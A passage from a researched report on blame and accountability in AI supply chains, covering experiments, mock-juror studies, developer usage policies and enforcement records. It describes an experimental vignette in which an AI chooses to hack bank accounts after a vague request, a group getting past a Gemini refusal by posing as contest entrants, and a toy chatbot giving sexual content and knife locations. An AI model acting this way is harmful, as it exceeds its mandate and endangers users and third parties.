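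Punishers took an average of $5.22 from first players who kept the $10 and $4.30 from those who sold for $10, according to the figures in Coffman's appendix. That is a reduction of about 18 per cent, much smaller than the 69 per cent in the Zurich game, although the rules differ too much for an exact comparison. Even this smaller reduction is striking, because the intermediary had made no decision. The 92-cent difference was not taken from anyone else, so using an intermediary can apparently reduce total blame as well as shift it.

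Of 64 players, 28 never punished the direct version more harshly than the version using a third party. The discount also depended on how the game was set up. In a version about taking money instead of keeping it, using a third party made no reliable difference, though a discount reappeared in a further version with 24 players. The "reward" in the title refers to a separate study of charitable giving, in which donors got less credit when an intermediary was more noticeable.

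In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman adapted the Zurich game so that a delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Delegating therefore ruled out a fair result. First players who delegated still received less punishment than those who chose an unfair split themselves, and delegates received more punishment than when the first player chose directly. The extra punishment of delegates disappeared when they only triggered a random draw.

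It seems that even an empty choice can attract blame. That gives some experimental support to the idea of a moral crumple zone.

### One case or two

A price increase for a cancer drug prompted the next set of experiments. In 2005 Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, but continued to manufacture them. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100.

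In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) asked 150 people to judge a drug company in a short story. Some read that the company had raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9. Others read that it had sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most unethical), readers gave the company 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the drug. They judged the sale less harshly even though it left patients paying more.

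A third group read both versions and judged the sale more unethical. Paharia and colleagues found the same reversal with a developer that sold contaminated land for housing without cleaning it, and with an electricity company that sold a coal plant to a dirtier operator.

The indirect version also did more harm, so the reversal may show only that $15 looks worse next to $9. It does not show that people stop caring about indirectness once they compare versions. Two further experiments therefore kept the price at $9 and varied what the company knew and controlled. In one, 518 people each read a single version, and in the other, 43 people rated all four.

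| What the company did | Rating when seen alone | Rating when seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid a firm to sell the drug at $9 under that firm's name | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version blamed the company less for every indirect arrangement, even in the last case, where it set the price by contract and hired the other firm as little more than a label. People who saw all four versions still blamed the company less for the plain sale, but not when it knew what would happen or had arranged it. They treated indirectness as a reason for leniency only where it left some doubt about the company's knowledge or control.

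That is close to the standard most people would defend if asked. But people rarely see these cases in sets of four. The refused rental applicant reads one letter from one developer, and the letter is unlikely to describe how the developer would have looked if it had screened her itself.

Pointing out a motive also brought judgments of the company closer to those of direct action. Paharia and colleagues told some readers that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press, and asked how much they thought this had influenced the decision. Readers who considered the motive before judging the company gave it 5.42, while those who considered it afterwards gave it 4.40. A separate group gave direct action 6.36. The two groups that considered the motive found it about equally plausible, so the readers who judged first could see the motive once it was raised but had not thought of it unprompted.

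In a final experiment, the readers themselves were the ones who might do harm. They rated how likely they were to hire a cleaner at $7 an hour, below the minimum wage of $8, or a cleaning firm at $6.50. Those who saw only one offer leaned towards the firm, although the difference could be due to chance, while those who saw both preferred to hire the cleaner directly. All of these experiments used ratings of short stories, and effects of one or two points on a ten-point scale are weak evidence of how a customer, a reporter or a regulator would treat a real company.

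### When an AI system does the harm

The older experiments involve people and companies, while *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adds an AI system to the chain. British and American participants read about a widely used AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and deserved blame, among other things. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could blame everyone heavily.

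When Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank, participants rated him at 82 for causing the loss and the AI at 62. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, his rating fell to 51 and the AI's rose to about 80. Letting the AI set its own goal as well made no further difference.

Another experiment added the developer. In the version with the malicious request, the developer knew from its tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with the innocent request, the developer had not run adequate security tests.

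Participants rated both the developer's causal role and its blame at 78 in the first story and 82 in the second. With the innocent request, these were the highest scores of any party, although the developer's score for causing the loss was not reliably higher than the AI's. The developer was not directly involved in the hacking, and its scores were similar whether the AI had followed orders or acted on its own initiative. On this evidence, describing an AI as autonomous does not reduce the developer's blame, though it may reduce the user's.

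Participants also held Brown less responsible when the story mentioned the developer, but only if his request was innocent. His rating for causing the loss fell from 51 to 38, and his blame rating from 50 to 36, even though this version also included criticism of him for going grocery shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. When Brown had asked for the break-in, mentioning the developer did not significantly reduce his causal rating or his blame. The comparison is between separate groups of participants in different studies, so it is weaker evidence than a single randomized experiment would give.

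Carro and Lagnado found a similar effect when they split the AI in two instead of adding a company. They told participants that a language model had planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" had carried it out. With the innocent request, Brown's causal rating was 25, half the rating when the AI was a single system. The tool scored 78 and the language model 69. Participants attributed less of the outcome to the user when the scenario had more parts, even though the user's conduct was the same.

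These findings are mostly compatible with the earlier experiments, in which distance from the harm brought leniency, because the experiments compared different things. Bartling and Fischbacher, Coffman, and Paharia and colleagues measured the difference between doing something oneself and doing it through someone else. Carro and Lagnado never had the developer itself hack the bank, so nobody knows how much higher its ratings would then have been. A party can also be judged more leniently for using an intermediary and still be judged harshly, as was the drug company that hid behind another firm's label and scored 6.62 out of 10.

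The participants also knew that the developer in these stories had itself done something wrong, by ignoring a warning or skipping tests. By contrast, a first player who hands over a choice has broken no rule, and a company that sells a drug may not have known what the buyer would do. Carro and Lagnado did not include a careful developer, so their results don't show whether people blame developers for being developers or for being careless. The drug experiments suggest that the developer's knowledge would matter a good deal.

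People may also assign blame differently when the last actor is a machine. The students in Zurich were less forgiving of a first player who hid behind a die than of one who hid behind a person. In an experiment by Carro and Lagnado that swapped the roles, a human who chose to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI received a causal rating of 93, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same for a human. If human intermediaries draw more blame away from the first actor than machines do, a separate company that deploys a developer's model should protect the developer more than the model's apparent independence does. This is a guess based on several different experiments, none of which tested it directly.

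### What happens to the AI's share

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who think the system was partly at fault have to assign its share to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who bears that share in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits, each over a loss of $100,000.

In one lawsuit, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company behind the system trains it on users' uploads unless they opt out. Strangers later extract long passages and post them online, and the author loses a book deal as a result. In another lawsuit, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up a website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. The other two cases concern a fake kidnapping call and a weight-loss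 plan.

The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed comprehension checks on both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI far more often when the company's system had contributed to the loss, in nearly 40 per cent of verdicts on the leaked novel compared with about 10 per cent on the weight-loss plan. Their tendency to see minds in the AI systems they used every day was only weakly related to whether they blamed the AI. Some treated the AI as a separate wrongdoer, while others blamed it but added that it could do only what the company had allowed.

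Three jurors each began by assigning 10 per cent of the fault for the novel's leak to the author, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the friend and 15 per cent to the AI. The table shows what could happen next. The last column covers a case in which the friend has no money and the company owes only its own share.

| | Author's fault | Company's fault | Friend's fault | What the author collects |
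|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror's new verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Second juror's new verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Third juror's new verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

With the AI removed from the case, the first juror gave its whole share of the blame to the company that built it. The second increased the remaining parties' shares in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the author's.

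How often this happens depends on where the AI's share of the blame should have gone. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the AI received some blame in 97 verdicts. If the company should inherit all of it, as an employer answers for an employee, then blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of them (73 per cent). If it is acceptable for everyone's blame to rise in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the calculation is possible (27 per cent). The lower figure is safer to quote because it does not assume that the company owed the whole share. Even so, some of the movement may be ordinary second thoughts, because everyone in the study went through the same two steps and there was no comparison group of people who just answered twice.

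These jurors were not looking for a rich company to blame. In the kidnapping case, there was no evidence that the scammer had used the recording made with the company's system, and in the weight-loss case, a doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe. Nguyen and colleagues report the jurors' second verdicts for 106 of the records on those two cases, and in 93 of those records the jurors assigned the company no fault.

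The jurors also rarely adjusted their verdicts to change who paid. In the last round, some of them learned of a legal rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault would greatly change the payment, such as a rule barring a victim who was half at fault from collecting anything. An on-screen calculator showed the result. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule. One juror who crossed it raised the company's fault from 10 per cent to exactly the 51 per cent needed to make it liable for the author's whole recoverable loss, citing an assurance about data safety that appeared nowhere in the case.

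Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to careless companies and users of generative AI. In the table above, this rule would protect the author when blame moves to a penniless friend. It would not help in the 23 of the 97 verdicts where blame moved only to the author. The study's participants were online volunteers with university degrees who decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue and then have to persuade one another.

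A larger gap is that the jurors never had to choose between a developer and a separate deployer, because in all four lawsuits one company both made the AI system and offered it to the public. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by saying that both are probably corporations and can settle the matter by contract. That is reasonable for two large firms, but if the deployer is too poor to pay, the jury's division of fault could decide how much the victim receives. The experiment closest to that situation would give jurors a developer, a small deployer and an injured stranger, and vary whether they saw only the developer's ban on the use or also saw its sales emails.

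## Interviews with engineers and studies of developers' terms

Many engineers who build parts of AI systems sincerely think that preventing harm is the job of someone else in the chain. Their employers often write that belief into their published terms by assigning duties to customers, and developers seldom report checking whether customers fulfill them.

### Somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The group included staff at eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. Employers increasingly wanted developers to consider what harm their systems might do, often by filling in a questionnaire. The interviewees readily agreed that harm was possible, but they nearly always thought that another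 team or firm should deal with it.

Their reasons varied with their place in the chain. A researcher who had devised a general way to improve machine-learning models could think of no worrying misuse beyond what anyone could already do with machine learning. Another participant compared the work to selling a pipe-making machine to someone who then uses it to make gun barrels. This comparison puts the speaker one step further from the misuse than the hammer maker, because the speaker makes only the equipment for making the tool.

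An engineer in the middle of the chain had built translation demonstrations out of open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He did not think it was his job to correct biased translations either, because any engineer who used his work would know about bias. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

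People close to the users felt more responsible in some ways. The technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality products for defence companies knew that his firm vetted its customers, but he was relieved that programme managers dealt with them, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modular design. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into self-contained parts that hide their inner workings, so that others can use them without understanding them. This makes software quicker to build, and companies divide up their staff in a similar way. Dealing with the people a product affects then becomes a task that nobody does unless a manager assigns it. One engineer said he had no time for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. A researcher who spoke to customers thought he might answer an ethics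 questionnaire better than the engineers, but filling it in was not his role. Some teams gave such forms to contractors.

The tenant-screening tool could go wrong in this way. One programmer writes a search that returns every court record under a given name, as the specification requires. Another passes the results to the model, which scores whatever it receives. Each part works as designed, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the records belong to the applicant.

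Growth makes the problem worse. One participant who knew all his current clients expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. Others used growth as a reason not to raise ethical questions, since raising them might slow sales.

The translation engineer seemed to be stating what he took to be plain facts, and Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. This matters for the charge of laundering because a company can end up with no honest account of its part in a harm even if none of its engineers meant to hide anything.

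Yet some participants had more control than this way of talking implies. One woman's team had a client that wanted software to track garment workers. She watched videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the software would record a worker's rest as doing nothing. The team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people. A customer could still have made that change, but with more effort.

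Twenty-seven interviews are enough to establish that some engineers hold these beliefs and to suggest how their work encourages them, but not to estimate what share of engineers think this way. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants identified as men. The study appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Many participants worked on components such as translation or computer vision, so staff who write usage policies at today's large developers might give different answers.

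Widder and Nafus suggest three remedies. The least disruptive is to keep modular design but attach a document to each model, where every firm records what it knows about the model's flaws and uses. A more demanding remedy is for customers to question their suppliers, under contracts that oblige the suppliers to answer. The most radical is to give up modular design and build software with the people it will affect. A team in North Carolina produced a patient intake form this way with community health workers, in a process that included weekly meetings for 19 months.

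Few developers of general-purpose models could work like the North Carolina team. Questions backed by contracts seem more practical, because the software firm could learn how the model handles people who share a name, and the developer could learn that the tool searches by name alone. But as Widder and Nafus acknowledge, this would not guarantee the applicant any say.

### How far each party can see

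Even a conscientious engineer may not know who the affected people are. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what an organisation can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly and perhaps those one step further on, but little beyond that. The developer in the tenancy case knows the software firm and may know that it sells to landlords, but does not know this landlord, let alone the applicant. The landlord, in turn, may not know whose model produced the score.

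Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines laws based on risk assessment. Judging a risk properly requires knowing both how the developer made the model and where a deployer is using it, and often nobody knows both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such supply chains. That seems too pessimistic, because the horizon hides individual cases much more than kinds of cases, and a developer can plan for the kinds.

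A firm can also change how much it knows about the uses of its technology. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI service providers usually do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend. One company in the interviews by Widder and Nafus offered the same machine-learning framework both as a free open-source release and as a download that required an email address. It could contact the people who signed up and ask about their work, but knew much less about the other users. When a developer says it could not see a use, it is therefore fair to ask what finding out would have required.

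The map of the supply chain by Cen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many organisations downstream of a developer have no direct supply link to it. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Anthropic had 236 direct supply links, counting both suppliers and customers, while 924 organisations lay within two steps downstream of it. At least 688 of those, about three-quarters, therefore had no direct supply link to Anthropic. For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, the figure was at least 544 of 611, or 89 per cent. In one chain, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

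These counts are better as an illustration than as a measurement. A cloud company two steps down the chain may be selling its customers storage rather than the developer's model, which would inflate the totals. The map also omits many real links, because private deals are missing and a small software firm that buys access with a credit card is unlikely to appear in a press release. The links it does include are fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 relationships against their sources, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status and four could not be checked.

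The same data show that the most connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the links between companies. The search began with 36 model providers, which exaggerates their importance. Still, if a few suppliers are central to so many chains, better questions from them would reach many deployers.

### What usage policies forbade in 2024

A usage policy lets a developer set rules for people whose use of its model it cannot see. In the fullest comparison so far, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had the most, at 69, followed by Cohere's and OpenAI's with 46 each. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Klyman counted a restriction only where its wording nearly matched that of its category,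 so a long list may partly reflect more detailed drafting.

All 30 policies prohibited illegal content. Twenty-six explicitly prohibited misinformation, the same number prohibited harassment, and 21 named child abuse material. Only eight restricted medical advice, and seven restricted weapons. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu forbade users to subvert state power or damage the honour of the state, reflecting Chinese regulations. Klyman suggests that some developers may have been responding more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm.

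Many other developers released models with no usage policy at all. Klyman gives seven examples:

- Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-VL
- EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX 20B
- Meta's MusicGen-Large
- Microsoft's Phi-2
- Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B
- Databricks's MPT-30B
- xAI's Grok-1

Some of these developers had good reasons, since a ban might deter researchers from testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Meta, Mistral and Databricks are also among the 30 developers with policies, because they restricted some products and not others. Mistral's terms restricted what customers could do with Mixtral through its API, but anybody could avoid those restrictions by downloading Mixtral-8x7B under a licence that didn't include them.

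Developers of open-weight models included an average of 24.5 prohibitions, slightly more than the average of 20 among developers that kept their weights private. Klyman suggests this may be because developers have less to lose from a ban they cannot enforce.

Developers have difficulty enforcing these restrictions in practice because they rarely hear of a breach. Enforcement also faces legal obstacles. Licences for model weights generally rely on copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all. According to one legal analysis that Klyman cites, under a common family of licences, someone who passes a model on has no duty to police the next user, and the developer cannot sue that user. If the software firm downloaded such a model, retrained it and passed it to a reseller, the developer might have no claim against the reseller's customers. The restrictions also may not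 cover other software that uses the model's output.

Developers that keep their weights private have more control, but users can often word a request to get past the safeguards. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 categories. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have had to run several quite different sets of checks. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies distributing other developers' models were using the available tools to enforce those developers' policies.

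Developers have repeatedly changed their terms. In July 2024, Meta began to let people use the output of its Llama 3.1 model to improve other AI models. Anthropic added an exemption for dealings between businesses and later removed it. A deployer that built its product around one version of the terms could have different duties a year later.

### What developers disclose

A published ban shows what a developer is willing to put in writing, but not whether anybody acts on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Klyman worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

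Five of the questions concern usage policies. All 13 companies disclosed which users and uses they permitted, including Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, which had each earlier released a model without a usage policy. The other three questions cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. The table shows seven companies' scores on these five questions and on three related groups of questions.

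| Company | Usage policy | Usage data | Who uses the model and for what | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Meta | 40% | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Mistral | 60% | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 80% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% less one question (80%) | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Average of all 13 | 69% | 25% | 29% | 43% |

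Anthropic was the only company to get full marks on usage policy, which it could do only by publishing enforcement statistics. Meta scored 40 per cent by passing only the two questions that every company passed, so it got no marks on the questions about how and how often it enforced its rules. In an earlier edition of the Index, which Klyman's 2024 paper cites, eight of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal against enforcement, and Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. The 2025 edition dropped the question about appeals.

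Companies can earn a point in the third group of questions by disclosing each model's largest government contracts. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on the whole group, so none of them earned that point.

A low score shows that a company disclosed little, but it may still be monitoring its customers in private. A high score can also mislead. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, yet Writer, which sells to businesses, scored 100 per cent on usage data. This is probably because the scoring rules can award a point to a developer that admits it lacks some information and names the party that has it. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lacked key information from their deployers. Rewarding such disclosure is sensible, because the refused applicant can then take their questions to the party that has the information.

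The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The fall is weak evidence that developers as a group became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made several questions stricter. Some companies did, however, withdraw information they had previously published.

### Tasks and blame

Since outsiders can rarely check enforcement, the wording of a term matters a good deal. Some terms assign a task to the party best able to do it, while others assign only blame or financial liability. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the customer would do differently because of the term, and whether the customer has the knowledge and means to do it.

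| Term | What the customer has to do | Can the customer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a qualified person must review a rental recommendation | Check the recommendation before acting on it | Yes, if the reviewer has time and can see the records |
| AI21 Labs: no automatic posting where more than 100 people may see it | Have a person approve each post | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 2): no use in operating heavy machinery | Avoid a field that the policy does not define | Only if the customer can tell what counts |
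| Bans on self-harm content, applied to a person in distress | Refrain from asking for it | Often not |
| Meta (Llama): the user covers third-party claims against Meta | Pay | Only as far as its money goes |

The example from AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, assigns a task most clearly. A deployer controls what it publishes and can easily have an employee review the model's output before it goes on the website. Klyman uses self-harm as a contrasting example. It may be reasonable to hold a user responsible for maliciously spreading self-harm material, but someone who turns to a model in a crisis is in no position to act as its safeguard. The developer can train the model to respond safely.

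The Llama licence is harder to classify. In the version Klyman quotes, users agree to indemnify Meta against third-party claims "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model. That sentence makes no exception for faults in the model. If the software firm had built its tool on Llama and the applicant sued Meta, the firm would apparently have to cover Meta's costs, even if the confusion of names began with Meta's training. The firm might avoid this if a court refused to enforce the clause or a statute made it unenforceable.

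An indemnity can still encourage care, because a solvent firm that expects to pay for every claim has a good reason to check doubtful records. But the economic case for leaving such terms alone assumed two firms that could pay claims and bargain over precautions. People accept the Llama licence by downloading a model, without negotiating, and many could never pay a large claim. When users can't pay, the clause gives Meta little protection and does nothing for the people harmed. Its main effect may be on how the case looks, since Meta can point to a user who agreed to be responsible.

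A liability cap, which limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other, can shift risk in the same direction. Suppose the software firm pays $20,000 a year for access to a model, and its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a court orders the firm to pay tenants $1 million for errors that came from the model, the firm can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The cap does not bind the tenants, but it can still hurt them if the firm fails, because a claim against a wealthy developer might have been the firm's most valuable remaining asset.

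A cap on a developer's liability can be reasonable, because a developer that charges a few cents per request could hardly insure every decision its customers make, and without a cap it might refuse to serve small firms. The cap is harder to defend when the same contract leaves the customer's obligations unlimited and the developer free to change the product. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that reserve the right to dictate how customers use a service, and to alter or withdraw it at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through its use. Helen Nissenbaum noticed a similar pattern among software sellers in the 1990s, who claimed strong ownership of their programs but denied liability for defects. Unlike those sellers, AI developers keep running the product after the sale.

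Contracts can also mislabel the parties. Under European data protection law, a "processor" handles personal data on another's instructions and has fewer duties than the "controller" who decides what happens to the data. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically call themselves processors even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court looks at who actually has control, whatever the contract says, but this only helps once someone brings a case.

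Large customers can also negotiate terms that differ from the published ones. Klyman notes that these contracts are generally private, so a regulator may see a broad ban without knowing which customers are exempt. A model can also appear unrestricted when its commercial users have agreed to limits. Buyers that might negotiate special terms include arms makers and governments. OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public policy in January 2024.

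### Whether a written ban deters anyone

Developers can reply that even an unenforced ban does some good. Klyman thinks that companies will probably comply with the terms of open-weight models because breaking them carries legal risk, and that most individual users don't want to generate forbidden content. A ban also gives an uneasy employee something to show a manager. The woman whose team stalled the garment-worker project had no other way to resist it, but a supplier's written ban on covert monitoring might have let her object openly.

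According to Klyman, developers that want as many commercial users as possible may leave out usage policies, because cautious lawyers could advise their clients to choose a model without restrictions. If lawyers do give that advice, it is indirect evidence that they take bans in usage policies seriously. But the client in that example takes the forbidden use to another developer's model, so the ban protects the first developer more than it protects the public.

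No one has measured how many firms drop a project because of a usage policy. Law-abiding firms would avoid much of the forbidden conduct anyway, since over 40 of the 127 restrictions concern content that may already be illegal. A policy can add more where the law is vague or doesn't cover the conduct, for example by requiring a person to review a rental decision. It can also deter harmless or useful projects. Klyman notes that a robotics company might give up a harmless project because Llama 2's policy did not define heavy machinery, and that bans on drug-related content could obstruct services that help people use drugs more safely.

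A term is likely to deter a firm most when the firm's lawyers can tell what it covers and expect the developer to enforce it. A tenant-screening company would have little reason to worry about a ban on tenant screening if the developer's sales staff were trying to sell to it.

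## Records of enforcement against customers and modifiers

Developers ban many individual accounts. Anthropic alone closed 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Much less is publicly known about enforcement against business customers, and in the best-documented cases an outsider exposed the problem before the developer acted. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can do little more than object.

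### From a flagged request to a ban

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has to detect a breach before it can enforce its rules. Much of this detection relies on classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second channel. For images of child abuse, Anthropic also uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images.

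According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children between January and June 2026. About five in six of them (12,614) came from hash matching, which detects material that somebody has already identified. A classifier that looks for uncatalogued images produced another 2,018.

Most misuse leaves no such distinctive evidence, and a neglected duty, such as the human review skipped in the tenancy case, may leave no evidence at all.

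The developer then has to decide whether a breach is serious enough to act on. This is harder with a business than with a single user, because one API account may carry the conversations of thousands of people. A homework service with a million pupils, for example, should not lose access to the model because forty of them asked how to make a bomb. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that the company bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account.

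But a threshold can also miss a product that seldom goes wrong and does serious harm when it does. Suppose a talking toy holds 100,000 conversations a month and 50 of them turn sexual. If the developer issues a warning only when 1 per cent of conversations break the rules, the toy would need 1,000 such conversations to trigger one. A threshold of 20 conversations would catch the toy, but also the homework service. A developer that knew which customers made toys could set a lower threshold for them.

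Anthropic can suspend a customer or end its access after a warning. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity. Members then see a notice when they log in and can ask for a review. Losing access is a severe penalty for a deployer because its product may stop working for all its users at once. That is a good reason to warn first, but a warning also gives a dishonest customer time to open another account.

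A banned user appeals by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. This protects customers against mistaken bans, but it doesn't help someone like the refused applicant, who has no account and would want the developer to investigate one it had left open.

Developers largely decide whether the public hears about enforcement against customers and modifiers. Klyman noted in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor AI companies' voluntary commitments in the United States obliged developers to enforce their usage policies. Chinese rules did require providers to act against illegal uses, for example by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

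### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes its count of banned accounts every six months. The table combines the latest figures with those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and in the editions of August 2025 and January 2026. The numbers of appeals and reversals for the second half of 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects companies' disclosures.

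| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This may be because more people were using Claude, more of them broke the rules, Anthropic got better at catching them, or a few operators opened thousands of accounts. Successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold, which suggests that Anthropic was making more mistakes, though it may have become more willing to admit them.

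The 42,000 reversals are only the mistakes that users contested and Anthropic accepted. If users who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The real number is probably lower, since users with a good case have more reason to appeal.

A ban does not always involve harmful use, because Anthropic also closes accounts that people create from countries it does not serve. The total number of bans also does not distinguish a student from a firm whose product reaches a million people, so it does not show how often Anthropic has cut off a deployer.

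A bigger difficulty is that outsiders do not know how many accounts broke the rules. Suppose two developers each ban 10,000 accounts, 9,000 of them rightly. If the first had 10,000 violators among its customers and the second had 300,000, the first caught 90 per cent of them and the second 3 per cent, yet both would publish the same count. A rising count is just as ambiguous, since it could come from stricter enforcement or from many more violators, most of whom are not caught.

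A developer could estimate how many accounts break its rules by reviewing a random sample, much as Meta samples what people view on Facebook to estimate how much of it violates its policies. Suppose a developer with 10 million accounts reviews 2,000 of them and finds 10 violators. That implies about 50,000 violators in total. If the developer then bans 20,000 of them, it is catching about 40 per cent. With so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 24,000 to 92,000, but even that range would be more useful than a count of bans alone. For business customers, reviewers would need to sample accounts in proportion to the number of people each product reaches, or they would spend most of their time on tiny accounts.

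### Misuse that developers found themselves

Developers also publish reports on particular cases, and in many of these they acted before any outsider had noticed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts it had traced to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human-rights demonstrations and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. They had also used it to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements.

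The ban ended ChatGPT's help with the tool, but the tool did not depend on OpenAI. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had detected a hacking campaign in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it and banned the accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Google's threat-intelligence group reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini models, mostly for research, translation and routine coding. In November 2025, it described a China-linked group that got past a Gemini refusal by pretending to take part in a hacking contest.

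In July 2024 Microsoft found that people were using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, to make forbidden images with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Closing the accounts would have punished the firms whose keys were stolen. Microsoft instead cut off the intruders and sued ten unnamed people that December. By February 2025 it had named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

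These reports are good evidence that developers can find determined wrongdoers in their traffic. They don't reliably show how many developers find, because each company chooses which cases to publish and cannot publish a case it missed. The people in the reports were hackers and propagandists who had strong reasons to hide, and the developers lost little by banning them. The reports are therefore weaker evidence of how developers treat a paying business that openly sells a faulty product.

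### The bear and its maker

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, makes Kumma, a plush bear with a chatbot inside. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of the bear in which an adult stood in for a child. Landymore describes the results in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and once asked which would be the most fun to try. With a model from Mistral, it told the tester where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches.

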